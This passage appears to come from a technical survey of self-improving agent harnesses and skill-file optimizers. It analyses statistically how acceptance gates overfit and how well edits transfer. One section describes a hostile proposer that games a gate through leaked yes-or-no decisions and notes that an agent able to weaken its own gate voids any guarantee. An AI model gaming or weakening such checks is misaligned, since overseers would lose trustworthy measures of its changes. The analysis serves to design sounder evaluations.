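In the fourth session, the agent completed more tasks in its own tests but showed no improvement on the 256 reserved tasks. The agent concluded that it had probably overfitted to its practice tasks and withdrew the edit. A 9-billion-parameter model from the same family edited itself without running any tests first, and its edit also failed the confirmation.

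The held-out results indicate how sensitive that confirmation was. When both versions ran the same task with the same seed, 15.5% of the pairs changed from failure to completion and 11.9% from completion to failure, so 27.4% flipped. At that rate, 256 tasks give a standard error of 3.3 points, and detecting the 3.6-point gain in completions would have taken about 1,660 tasks. The confirmation could approve the good edit only because it also measured wasted steps, which vary much less than completions. It protects less well against harm. An edit that truly lowered completions by 3 points would show a fall of more than two standard errors only about 14% of the time. The large standard error also means that the failed confirmation in the fourth session does not rule out a small real gain.

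## How a gate overfits to its own tasks

Fan and colleagues could trust their confirmation test because no earlier decision had used its tasks. Most loops set aside no such tasks and score every candidate on the same selection tasks. The selection score then drifts above the agent's true pass rate for two reasons. Some candidates score high by luck, and the gate is more likely to accept them. Each decision also reveals information about the hidden selection tasks, which affects what the loop tries next.

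### Picking the best of many noisy scores

With 100 pass-or-fail tasks and a true pass rate near 50%, a score has a standard error of about √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or 5 percentage points. If a loop tests 20 candidates that are all as good as the incumbent, the best one would appear to gain about 9 points on average, because the highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The best of 5 would appear to gain about 6 points, and the best of 100 about 13.

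In a real loop the errors are not independent, because every candidate runs the same tasks. If the 100 tasks happen to be easy, all the scores rise together and no candidate looks better than another. Only the part of the error that differs between versions matters. If a share f of the n tasks flips between any two equally good versions, the best of 20 appears to gain about

1.87 × √(f ÷ 2n).

With 100 tasks, that is 4.2 points if ten tasks flip and 5.9 if twenty do.

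Rerunning the same tasks corrects only for run-to-run variation. A candidate that happens to suit these 100 tasks will keep scoring well on them, and only new tasks can reveal the overfitting.

Choosing settings by their test scores can cause the same overfitting as a gate. Yang and colleagues ran SkillOpt 20 times on LiveMath with the default data split, varying the batch sizes, edit budget, schedule and end-of-epoch samples. The 20 test scores average 60.6 with a standard deviation of 3.9, so even if all the settings were equally good, the best run would beat the average by about 7 points. The best run scored 66.9, which is 6.3 points above the average. The paper's main results report this same score for LiveMath, and their scores for SearchQA (87.3) and SpreadsheetBench (80.7) also equal the highest of the 20 runs. If the reported scores were chosen because they were the highest, they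 were selected using the test tasks, and the default run's lower scores are safer estimates (61.3 for LiveMath, 87.1 for SearchQA and 77.5 for SpreadsheetBench).

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, measured how large a gain selection alone can produce. They ran SkillOpt, SkillAdam and a third system, GEPA, with two models on three benchmarks of long tasks in command-line work, customer service and business workflows. Each selection set had 30 tasks, except the one for command-line work, which had 9. They then replayed each acceptance rule on candidates identical to the starting skill file. To do this, they estimated each task's chance of success from the starting file's runs, drew new results at those rates, and used the rule to choose among these results as if they came from different candidates.

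With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, SkillOpt and GEPA reported gains of 3 to 17 points on the selection tasks. The replays produced gains at least that large between 56% and 94% of the time. One reason is that these runs measured their gains from the lowest of the starting file's two or three scores. SkillAdam reported gains of 20 to 40 points because it adds up the margins of all accepted edits, each measured on a batch of about ten tasks. A strict gate rejects any edit that lowers the score, so the sum includes lucky gains without the unlucky losses that would offset them.

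On tasks outside the selection set, the 16 finished skill files beat the starting file by an average of only 0.1 points over three test runs each. The ten files from SkillOpt and GEPA had fixed 12.5% of the selection tasks and broken 2.7%, but they fixed 8.9% of the test tasks and broke 6.9%. The exception was business workflows with the model GPT-6-Luna, where all three files gained 4 to 6 points on the test tasks, although SkillOpt's and GEPA's selection scores had hardly changed.

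These loops started from a competent hand-written procedure, which left less room for improvement. When Zhou and colleagues started from a three-word file instead, using GPT-6-Luna, SkillOpt gained 18 points on the business tasks and GEPA gained 19. Those gains only brought them level with their own runs from the hand-written file, and neither method gained anything on customer service.

Requiring a candidate to win twice is a partial remedy that takes little extra effort. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, a gate that required one win accepted 24% to 41% of unchanged candidates, and a gate that required a second win on the same tasks accepted 6% to 17%. The stricter gate still kept 55% to 94% of edits that truly solved two more selection tasks.

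### What each decision gives away

Adaptively reusing the selection tasks leaks information about them, even when the proposer never reads them. Each acceptance is a sign that an edit helps on more of the hidden tasks than it hurts, and later edits build on the accepted ones.

As an extreme case, suppose the selection set has 100 true-or-false questions on which the agent can only guess, so its true pass rate is 50%. A hostile proposer writes 20 rules, each of which answers any question "true" or "false" based on irrelevant features of its wording. The proposer learns only whether each rule scored above half at the gate. It reverses the rules that scored below half and instructs the agent to follow the majority of the 20. Each rule, after any reversal, agrees with the right answers on about 54% of the selection questions by chance. The majority vote scores about 64% on those questions but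 still 50% on new ones. In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind on the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions.

A short derivation limits the damage that any proposer can do. Take a single version of the agent, fixed before anyone looks at the selection tasks. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, says that its score on n independent tasks exceeds its true pass rate by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2nε²). Now let the loop make k decisions, and let the gate answer only yes or no. With the training records and the proposer's random choices held fixed, the final version depends only on those answers, so there are at most 2^k versions it could be. The probability that any of them exceeds its true pass rate by more than ε is at most 2^k × e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving gives

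ε = √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ (2n)).

For k = 20, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is √(16.86 ÷ 200) = 0.29. With 95% confidence, the final version's selection score is at most 29 points too high. The table applies the same argument to other uses of 100 tasks.

| Use of the 100 selection tasks | Possible final versions | Limit on the error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Score one version fixed in advance | 1 | 12 |
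| Pick the best of 20 versions fixed in advance | 20 | 17 |
| Make 20 yes-or-no decisions in sequence, stopping after four acceptances | 6,196 | 24 |
| Make 20 yes-or-no decisions in sequence | 1,048,576 | 29 |
| Reveal the exact score in each of 20 rounds | 101²⁰ | 69 |

The last row matters because many loops give the proposer more than a yes or no. SkillOpt's buffer, for example, shows the proposer how far each rejected candidate's score fell.

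The 29-point limit covers the worst possible proposer, so it doesn't predict the error for an ordinary one. Even the hostile proposer in the example reached only 14 points. A model that writes sensible rules about loading workbooks has far fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the hidden tasks. For the same reason, a limit above 100 points means there is no guarantee, but it doesn't show whether the loop has overfitted. The formula is more useful for showing how the number of tasks needed grows with the number of decisions. Keeping the worst case to 5 points takes about 3,400 selection tasks for 20 decisions and about 6,100 for 40.

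### Why a cap must cover the total

The formula does not depend on the size of an edit. Twenty decisions about one-line edits allow as many final versions as twenty decisions about complete rewrites. Small edits can even raise the limit on the error, because the same amount of change takes more decisions. If a loop tests 80 edits one at a time instead of in 20 bundles of four, the limit rises from 29 points to 54.

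Limiting the total number of edits in the finished file does help. Suppose someone wrote a pool of 80 edits before looking at any selection result. A loop that adds or removes one edit per round can eventually reach all 2⁸⁰ combinations, and the limit is again 54 points. If the finished file may contain at most four of the 80 edits, only 1,666,981 versions are possible, counting the original, and the limit falls to 29 points. That holds however many candidates the loop tests, even if it receives every score, because the calculation already covers every version it could select.

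Small edits may still reduce the inflation that comes from picking the best of many scores, because similar versions tend to pass and fail the same tasks. If an edit flips the result on 10% of tasks instead of 20%, the apparent gain of the best of 20 useless candidates falls from 5.9 points to 4.2. But it can't fall below the level that the model's randomness produces.

RRSI's results on legal work are consistent with a modest benefit from constraints in general. Xia and colleagues' constraints reduced the gain on the tasks used for editing from 3.4 points to 1.1, while the gain on held-out legal tasks was 2.3 points with the constraints and 2.0 without. The acceptance rules seem to have contributed more to these differences than the edit budget and the other proposal constraints did, since removing the proposal constraints barely changed the score on the editing tasks.

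Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, prove a general version of the point about totals. They measure the flexibility of a family of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples the family can label in every possible way. A family is learnable, in their sense, if some amount of data is enough to choose a nearly optimal member, whatever source the data come from. Their first theorem is that a self-modifying learner keeps this guarantee if and only if all the classifiers it could reach, taken together, have a finite VC dimension.

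The condition "taken together" matters because a family with only one classifier has a VC dimension of zero, yet a learner that moves between such families in small steps may be able to reach every possible classifier. The union of the families then has no finite VC dimension, even if each new version passes a check for simplicity.

Their second theorem describes a gate with two conditions. Before looking at the validation data, the builder fixes a family G whose VC dimension is at most K. The builder also finds an ε such that, with high probability, the measured error of every member of G is within ε of its true error. The gate accepts a candidate only if

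- it belongs to a class of classifiers that lies entirely inside G, and
- its measured error is lower than the incumbent's by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is a margin chosen in advance.

Every accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least τ, because the candidate's true error is at most its measured error plus ε, which is at most the incumbent's measured error minus (ε + τ), which is at most the incumbent's true error minus τ. Because ε covers all of G at once, the loop can reuse the same validation data for any number of edits. It will also stop eventually, since the error can fall by τ only a finite number of times.

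The theorem requires validation examples drawn independently from one unchanging source and separate from the training data. The starting version must belong to G. Nobody may tune G, ε or τ on the validation results, and the agent must not be able to weaken the gate. The paper adds a guarantee about how close the final classifier comes to the best in its class, but it assumes the learner finds the version with the lowest training error, which no proposer of text edits can ensure.

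The requirement is severe for a skill file. Suppose the file may contain any combination of 20 optional rules written in advance. With 100 tasks and 95% confidence, ε is about 30 points, so a candidate has to gain 59 points plus the margin. The spreadsheet agent starts at 60%, so no candidate could gain enough to pass. Capping only the file's length constrains it even less. If a file may contain any 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, keeping the one-sided error below 5 points takes about 4.3 million tasks. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that modern networks often generalize much better than such worst-case theory guarantees. Most harness loops don't meet the theorem's requirements for a guarantee.

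*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a two-part gate. One part estimates how a change affects failed tasks, and the other estimates how much it disrupts tasks the agent should retain. Each estimate has an error bound. If a self-modification loop keeps using the same validation set, those bounds have to cover every change the loop could reach.

### Ways to reuse tasks more safely

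Blum and Hardt designed their remedy, the Ladder, for competition leaderboards. It keeps the best score so far and reports a new one only if a submission beats it by a set step. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the competitor learns only that the submission didn't improve on the best score by enough. The Ladder's worst-case error grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

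A gate can use the same rule. With a step of 5 points, a score that starts at 60% can rise at most eight times. For 1,000 proposals to a gate with 100 tasks, the counting argument then limits the error to 49 points. With 1,000 unrestricted yes-or-no decisions, the limit exceeds 100 points and is useless. Over 20 proposals, the Ladder barely changes the limit. The Ladder suits long runs that accept few edits, but it rejects any edit that raises the score by less than the step.

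The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in 2015, handles a wider range of questions. For each question, such as a candidate's pass rate, the algorithm compares the average on the training data with the average on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the holdout average with random noise added. After a set number of these noisy answers, the analyst needs new data. Dwork and colleagues used random labels to demonstrate overfitting to a holdout. No classifier can have a true accuracy above 50% on such labels, but one built by repeatedly consulting an ordinary holdout scored above 60% on that holdout. The reusable version prevented this.

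The noise has to be large enough to hide the result of any single task. With only 100 tasks, the standard method has to add noise averaging 10 points to keep one task from changing the probability of any answer by more than about 10%, and most edits add less than 10 points to the score.

Using fresh tasks is simpler and gives a stronger result. If each of 20 decisions uses its own 100 tasks, nothing learned from one batch can fit the next. This takes 2,000 tasks and 4,000 runs, because the incumbent has to run every batch too. A gate that reuses one set and stores the incumbent's score needs only 100 tasks and 2,100 runs. Fan and colleagues' confirmation test reduces the number of fresh tasks needed by using them only on candidates that have already won on reused ones. Drawing a new sample from a small pool does not provide fresh tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with DeepSeek, SkillAdam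 drew ten tasks at each step from the same 30, so every task soon came up again.

Even a gate with fresh tasks accepts some lucky candidates, so the final version still needs its own test.

### Auditing Self-Harness

Zhang and colleagues tested Self-Harness with three models on three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2, SWE-bench Verified and AppWorld, where an agent works across several simulated apps. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the final harness improved on both the tasks used for editing (held-in) and the held-out tasks.

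The gate rejects edits that lower the score on the held-out tasks, which partly explains why all nine results were improvements. The size of each gain is more informative. The paper gives percentages, which can be converted into whole numbers of passes because each held-out task ran twice.

| Held-out tasks | MiniMax M2.5 | Qwen3.5 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 (42 attempts) | 17 → 26 | 10 → 16 | 18 → 24 |
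| SWE-bench Verified (66 attempts) | 23 → 27 | 12 → 26 | 32 → 33 |
| AppWorld (180 attempts) | 82 → 99 | 36 → 80 | 74 → 140 |

For MiniMax M2.5 on Terminal-Bench, the reported held-out rise from 40.5% to 61.9% matches 17 and 26 passes in 42 attempts, or two attempts at each of 21 tasks. On the held-in tasks, passes rose from 37 to 43 in 86 attempts. Combining the two sets gives 54 passes before and 69 after in 128 attempts, or 42.2% and 53.9%. These are the overall figures the paper reports, which confirms the split.

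Nine more passes is a gain of 21.4 points. If all the attempts were independent, its standard error would be

√((0.405 × 0.595 + 0.619 × 0.381) ÷ 42) = 0.107,

and the 95% interval would run from about 0.5 to 42 points. The attempts are not fully independent. Two attempts at the same task tend to agree, which widens the interval, while both harnesses ran the same tasks, which narrows it. Results for each task would settle which effect is larger.

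The interval also doesn't account for selection. A harness that was lucky on these 21 tasks was more likely to be kept than an unlucky one, though this inflates the gain less than choosing the highest held-out score would. The same harness gained only 7 points on the held-in tasks, whose failures prompted the edits. Nothing in the method would make an edit help three times as much on tasks the proposer never saw, so the held-out gain is probably partly luck. Over all 64 tasks, the gain is 11.7 points, with an interval from about 0 to 24 on the same assumption.

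Luck and selection cannot plausibly explain the largest results. GLM-5 went from 74 to 140 passes on AppWorld, a gain of 37 points over 90 tasks, and Qwen3.5 gained 24 points there. Both models' final harnesses included instructions to fetch every page of records before acting and to distinguish requests for action from requests for information. These instructions address faults that could easily recur across many tasks. On SWE-bench, GLM-5 gained only one pass, and without it the claim of nine improvements out of nine would fail.

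Zhang and colleagues used 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so they could have run a clean test on the other 400. Running the original and final harnesses once on each of those tasks would reliably detect a gain of about 6 percentage points if 20% of the tasks changed between pass and fail.

### Equal computation and unseen tasks

A loop that runs every task many times also gets many chances to solve it. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether evolving a harness does better than using the same number of attempts in simpler ways. They used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each method got five attempts per task and started from a harness with only a shell tool.

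Parallel sampling makes five separate attempts with the original harness. Sequential refinement makes five attempts in sequence, each informed by the one before. Harness evolution is Lin and colleagues' AHE without the component that looks up existing harnesses elsewhere. A fourth method, harness scaling, rewrites the harness separately for each task. The table shows average percentages over the three models. The methods received feedback from the task's tests only in the second column, where a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

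| Method | Without test feedback | Solved at least once, with test feedback |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Without test feedback, the evolved harness did slightly worse than a single attempt with the original. With feedback, five attempts through successive harnesses scored three points lower than five through the unchanged one. That gap is small enough to be partly chance, but it is no evidence that the edits made new tasks solvable. However, sampling several attempts and keeping one that passes requires a test for every task, which a user with a new request seldom has, so an evolved harness might still be worthwhile if it raised the success rate of a single attempt.

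The best evolved harness passed 69.7% of single attempts on average, only 2.1 points more than the original, even on the tasks that had guided its evolution. Wang, Zhu and colleagues then split the benchmark into 45 tasks for evolution, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for testing. On the test tasks, the evolved harness gained 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, gained nothing with GPT-5.4 and lost 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini, for an average change of about zero. Doubling the number of rounds for Claude Opus 4.6 turned its gain into a loss of 0.3 points.

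They interpret the flat result as severe overfitting, but the gain on the searched tasks was only 2.1 points, so it looks more like the loop found little in the first place. The test was also weak. Each of the ten selection tasks was worth 10 points, so the choice among harnesses was close to random. Two runs of 34 tasks with three models make 204 attempts per harness. If 20% of those change outcome between harnesses, the average gain has a standard error of at least 3.1 points, and the test could easily have missed a true improvement of 5 points.

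Harness changes were much more useful in long games. In the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar world. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when refining under a fixed harness and 77.5 with harness scaling, while GPT-5.6 Terra went from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote their own tools, such as one that compares successive frames, and used each about ten times per game. On a set of strategy and simulation games, the gains were 6.4 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.9 for GPT-5.4. Each harness is meant to fit one game closely and is scored only on that game. The results therefore show that a model can build a useful harness when it has detailed feedback and plenty of room to improve, but not whether that harness works on other tasks.

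### When heavy reuse does little harm

SkillOpt provides the strongest evidence that a gate with few tasks can find improvements that last. Yang and colleagues plot selection and test scores after each epoch on three benchmarks and report that the selection scores track the test scores. Even the run with default settings scored higher than GPT-5.5 did without a skill file, by 9.4 points on SearchQA, 35.7 on SpreadsheetBench and 23.7 on LiveMath.

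These gains and Zhou and colleagues' null result are compatible. Yang and colleagues measured from an agent with no skill file, on shorter tasks where a few faults, such as writing formulas the checker could not read, caused many of the failures. An edit that repairs such a fault stands out even on a few dozen tasks. The loops also accepted only one to four updates each, which left little opportunity for lucky edits to accumulate. Zhou and colleagues started after someone had already written down the obvious advice, and the remaining differences were small enough for noise to decide. (SkillOpt's test tasks do share a source with its selection tasks, so the LiveMath shortcut about stronger results raises both scores.)

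Reusing older machine-learning benchmarks also seems to have caused less overfitting than the worst-case theory might suggest. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models ranked in nearly the same order, and gains in accuracy on the old images corresponded to larger gains on the new ones. Overfitting through reuse should have made the gains on the new images smaller, so the researchers attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder images. In the same year, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle and found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the public leaderboards.

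Sample size explains much of this. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so the best of 20 equally good models would appear to gain at most 0.4 points by chance, compared with 9 points on 100 tasks. Similarity between models also helps. Horia Mania and colleagues showed in 2019 that image classifiers make many of the same mistakes, which leaves less independent noise to select from. Successive versions of a skill file probably share many mistakes too, but a gate with 30 tasks lacks the protection of a large sample.

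## What transfer to very different domains would require

Recht and colleagues gathered their new test images using the same procedure that had produced the old ones, so the classifiers faced about as small a shift as possible. Edits learned on spreadsheets would have to work across a much larger shift to help with contracts or chemistry. The table lists shifts from smallest to largest.

| What is new | What stays the same | Example for the spreadsheet agent |
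|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Benchmark, model and harness | Unused workbooks from the same source |
| Model | Tasks, checker and harness | A smaller model reads the skill file |
| Harness | Tasks, checker and model | The skill file moves to another coding agent |
| A nearby benchmark | The kind of work | Workbook requests from another source |
| Another benchmark in the field | The broad profession | Reports, slides and email |
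| The field | Perhaps only the use of tools | Repairing software or grading proofs |

The order is a rough guide to difficulty, but success at one level is weak evidence about the levels below it.

### New models and new harnesses

Yang and colleagues ran finished SkillOpt files, unchanged, in settings that were not used to train them. The last column shows how a file trained in the new setting performed.

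| Move | Benchmark | No file | Transferred file | File trained there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-mini | Spreadsheets | 36.1 | 45.5 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-nano | Spreadsheets | 23.5 | 26.5 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-mini | LiveMath | 14.7 | 19.2 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-nano | LiveMath | 23.2 | 28.8 | 27.2 |
| Codex to Claude Code | Spreadsheets | 22.1 | 81.8 | 80.4 |
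| Claude Code to Codex | Spreadsheets | 27.5 | 71.1 | 85.0 |
| Codex to Claude Code | LiveMath | 40.8 | 42.4 | 56.5 |
| Claude Code to Codex | LiveMath | 35.2 | 48.0 | 78.4 |

Every transferred file beat having no file, but the share of the gain that transferred varied widely. On spreadsheets, GPT-5.4-mini got 82% of the gain from a file of its own (9.4 of 11.4 points), while the smaller GPT-5.4-nano got 16%.

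The largest gain, 59.7 points, came from moving a file of spreadsheet instructions from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to Claude Code, Anthropic's. The model (GPT-5.5), the tasks and the checker stayed the same. Yang and colleagues think the file contains general workbook procedures, such as inspecting the structure first and writing computed values. In a related run, SkillOpt learned to write values whenever the grader reads cells, even if the request mentions a formula such as XLOOKUP. A rule like that works in any harness, as long as the checker is the same.

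On LiveMath, the same move gained 1.6 points, about two questions out of 125, while training in Codex had gained 43.2 points. The model and the questions were the same, so most of the 43.2-point gain must have depended on how the agent worked inside Codex.

Xia and colleagues changed only the model when they took an RRSI harness evolved with Gemini 3.5 Flash and ran it with the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, on the Terminal-Bench tasks that had guided the editing. The gain shrank from 14.1 points with the original model to 3.4 with the weaker one, which went from 20 passes to 26 in 178 attempts.

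Shah and Kathrotia transferred their harnesses in the opposite direction, to the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of the same 40.

| Harness | Gemini 3.8 Flash (used for editing) | Gemini 4 Argon (new) | Tokens per task with Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 2 | 4 | 140,400 |
| Text rules only | 1 | 6 | 143,900 |
| Full rewrite | 17 | 12 | 284,700 |
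| One module at a time | 16 | 15 | 64,800 |

With the new model, the modular harness solved 11 more tasks than the starting version. If the results are independent, the 95% interval for that gain is about 10 to 45 percentage points, so some of the improvement clearly carried over. Extra computation can't explain the gain, because the modular harness used less than half as many tokens. The full rewrite kept 8 of its original 15-task gain. Shah and Kathrotia attribute the loss to Argon's longer reasoning, which accumulated over 28 turns of uncompressed context. But the difference between 15 tasks solved and 12 is too small to rank the two methods.

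Both of these experiments stayed within one company's models. *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) describes a swap of complete skill sets between models from different companies, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The borrowed skills helped, though less than skills the receiving model had evolved itself. The same was true of a swap between Claude Code and Codex. In *FreeEvolve* (2026), harnesses evolved with a Claude Opus model ran unchanged with the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. The paper's own method kept an average gain of 5.3 points across four such settings, but several rival methods' gains on one benchmark shrank or became losses.

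The system that writes the skills matters too. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) tested skills written by three other agents on an agent called Hermes. Hermes's success rate over 75 tasks rose from 37.2% to 51.9% with MUSE-Autoskill's skills and to 46.0% with Claude Code's, but was 37.0% with Codex's. MUSE-Autoskill and Codex had written skills for the same number of tasks, so the number of tasks covered doesn't explain the gap between them.

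A study with one target model can't show whether a harness suits other models, however many benchmarks it covers. Ursekar and colleagues compared ways of optimizing an agent on five benchmarks, but the agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini in all of them. Their full VeRO toolkit raised the average performance of this GPT-4.1 mini agent by 8 points over Claude Code alone.

### From one benchmark to the next

Yang and colleagues also trained a skill file on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, and tested it on another, Omni-MATH. The file raised scores by 3.7 points with GPT-5.4, 1.8 with GPT-5.4-mini and 1.3 with GPT-5.4-nano. If 10% of answers change between right and wrong from one version to the other, reliably detecting a true gain of 1.3 points takes about 4,600 questions. All three results are positive, but they are not independent successes because they came from the same file.

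A larger experiment changed the programming language but kept the same kind of work and scoring. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, evolved harnesses on bug reports from Python projects, then tested them on 108 later Python tasks and on 107 still newer tasks in five languages, 20 of which were in Python. They re-ran four existing methods with separate training, validation and test tasks, and added a fifth, VERSE, which lets the proposer run draft edits before submitting them and rewrite its own tools and notes between rounds. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three test runs.

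| Harness | Later Python tasks | Tasks in five languages |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 34.0 | 27.4 |
| Meta-Harness | 39.2 | 28.7 |
| AHE | 34.0 | 26.2 |
| Self-Harness | 29.6 | 29.3 |
| HarnessX | 32.7 | 27.4 |
| Meta-Harness with VERSE | 42.3 | 37.7 |

Meta-Harness's gain of 5.2 points on Python fell to 1.2 in the mixed set. The other three methods gained nothing on Python. (In HarnessX's case, validation had chosen the starting harness, so its row shows how much the same harness varies when someone tests it again.)

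With VERSE, the gain persisted, at 8.3 points on Python and 10.3 on the mixed set. With VERSE added, the other three methods scored 2.8 to 10.3 points above the starting harness on the mixed set. These results are encouraging, but each figure comes from a single search. When Wang, Ge and colleagues added VERSE to Meta-Harness without letting the proposer rewrite its own tools, the gain was under one point on both sets.

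*Harmony Harness* labels each component as general or specific to a benchmark and loads only the general ones on other benchmarks. Harnesses evolved on each of two secure programming benchmarks, BaxBench and SecRepoBench, were tested on the other. Harmony Harness gained 14.2 points on BaxBench and 23.3 on SecRepoBench, while Meta-Harness lost 3.6 and 10.0. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 28 and 30 tasks, so Harmony Harness's gains would be four and seven tasks, and Meta-Harness's losses one and three. The results on a third benchmark, CWEval, are more persuasive because it has 357 tasks, each asking for a single function. There, the harness evolved on BaxBench gained 13.9 points on tasks in C and 14.3 on tasks in C++, two languages that BaxBench lacks.

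Changing the topic inside one simulated world is a similar step. In *EvolvingBrain* (2026), an agent built a skill library on six themes of DiscoveryWorld, a simulation of scientific investigations, then used the library unchanged on 30 tasks from two other themes. Success rates rose by 10 to 11 percentage points with each of three models.

### Overfitting to tasks and specializing to a benchmark

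A harness can lose its gain in a new setting because it overfitted to the editing tasks or because it specialized. An overfitted harness loses the gain even on fresh tasks from the same benchmark, while a specialized one keeps it on those tasks and loses it on another benchmark. Xia and colleagues' comparison of five methods separates these cases.

All five methods started from the same harness, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the frozen model, and edited the harness using 120 tasks from the legal benchmark Harvey LAB. The finished harnesses then ran unchanged on 40 new legal tasks and on three other benchmarks of office and professional work. One method, HarnessX, assembles a harness from standard parts and adjusts them using execution records. Another, TTHE (test-time harness evolution), keeps several candidates and uses a model to choose between them. The table gives each gain over the starting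 harness in points, calculated from the paper's scores.

| Method | Editing tasks | Fresh legal tasks | JobBench | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | +3.6 | +2.3 | +1.1 | +0.3 | +1.5 |
| HarnessX | +2.4 | +2.2 | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| AHE | +1.3 | +1.8 | +1.2 | −1.6 | −1.1 |
| TTHE | +1.7 | +1.6 | −0.8 | −1.8 | −2.5 |
| RRSI | +1.1 | +2.3 | +4.7 | +3.5 | +3.7 |

The results show little overfitting to tasks. Every method gained at least 1.6 points on fresh legal tasks, and only Meta-Harness lost a noticeable part of its gain. Scores on those tasks all fall between 88.5 and 89.2, so testing on them alone would have made the five methods look equally good. On the other benchmarks, RRSI gained about four points on average and Meta-Harness about one, while HarnessX, AHE and TTHE had no average gain.

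The text of the harnesses suggests why. Meta-Harness added a 730-word work method that organizes the answer around citations, controlling rules, severity and recommended fixes, which closely follows the legal benchmark's grading scheme. TTHE added about 8,500 words of instructions, about 1,000 of which apply only to documents with tracked changes. On a benchmark without such documents, those 1,000 words only take up context. RRSI's four accepted edits make the agent check its work before finishing. Three of them are small programs that reopen the file the agent has written and report what is missing, such as a source value that appears nowhere in the output, which would be a fault in any profession.

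Xia and colleagues give 95% intervals only for their own method's gains. These are 2.9 to 7.4 points on JobBench, 1.8 to 6.9 on GDPval and 1.4 to 7.5 on APEX-Agents. The rival methods have no intervals, so their losses of about a point could be due to chance. The gains are also hard to compare between benchmarks, because GDPval measures how often judges prefer the agent's work to a human expert's, while APEX-Agents measures how often the agent's work meets every criterion in a task's rubric.

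RRSI transferred in two other fields as well, each time with a harness evolved in that field. A gain of 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench became 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified, and 1.4 when Xia and colleagues repeated the search. In engineering design, a gain of 4.9 points became 4.3 on another benchmark, Frontier-Eng, which awards credit for gold, silver and bronze results. That equals two extra golds among 47 tasks. (The abstract gives 4.3 points as the largest gain outside the editing benchmarks, but the tables show 4.7, on JobBench.)

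### Leaving the field

Legal work and general office work both produce documents. Results are less consistent when experiments apply a frozen skill to less similar domains. *GDPevo* (2026) tests skills on business tasks in three areas: customer records, company resources and finance. Skills that one method wrote from five tasks in one area lowered the score in five of the six transfers to another area, by as much as 5.0 points. Each area has only five test tasks, so any single transfer is weak evidence, but the overall pattern shows no sign of reliable transfer.

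A skill that helps in one domain can also be useless in another. *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that a memory skill raised the score by 0.084 on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on encyclopedia articles, the estimated effect was −0.035, with a 95% interval that included zero, so the benefit did not carry over, but the result does not establish harm.

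*From Memory to Skills* (2026) reports the most favorable cross-domain result. Its agent began work in one domain with memory and skills from another, and in all six pairings it scored 2.6 to 5.1 points higher than an agent that learned only in the target domain. But the agent kept learning in the target domain before the test, so the experiment measures a head start, which helps only builders who can keep training the agent in the new domain.

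### Carrying over the method of improvement

A system might get this kind of head start from a better method of improving itself, without any knowledge of the new domain. To test this, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues extended the Darwin Gödel Machine in *Hyperagents* (2026). Their editable program consists of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which acts as the proposer. The meta agent may rewrite the whole program, including itself. The model and the rule for choosing the next version to modify stay fixed.

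The program first evolved for 100 rounds on two jobs at once, predicting whether machine-learning conferences had accepted papers and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The share of correct predictions on test tasks rose from zero to 0.710, partly because the original program had not answered in the required format. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues reserved a third job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, for the transfer test.

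The evolved programs scored 0.0 when applied unchanged to mathematics grading. The transferred meta agent then spent 50 rounds writing new task agents for this domain, choosing among them by their agreement with expert graders. The table shows the median gain over five runs when different parts of the program were carried over.

| What came from the earlier run | Gain after 50 rounds (95% interval) |
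|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) |
| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0 to 0.560) |
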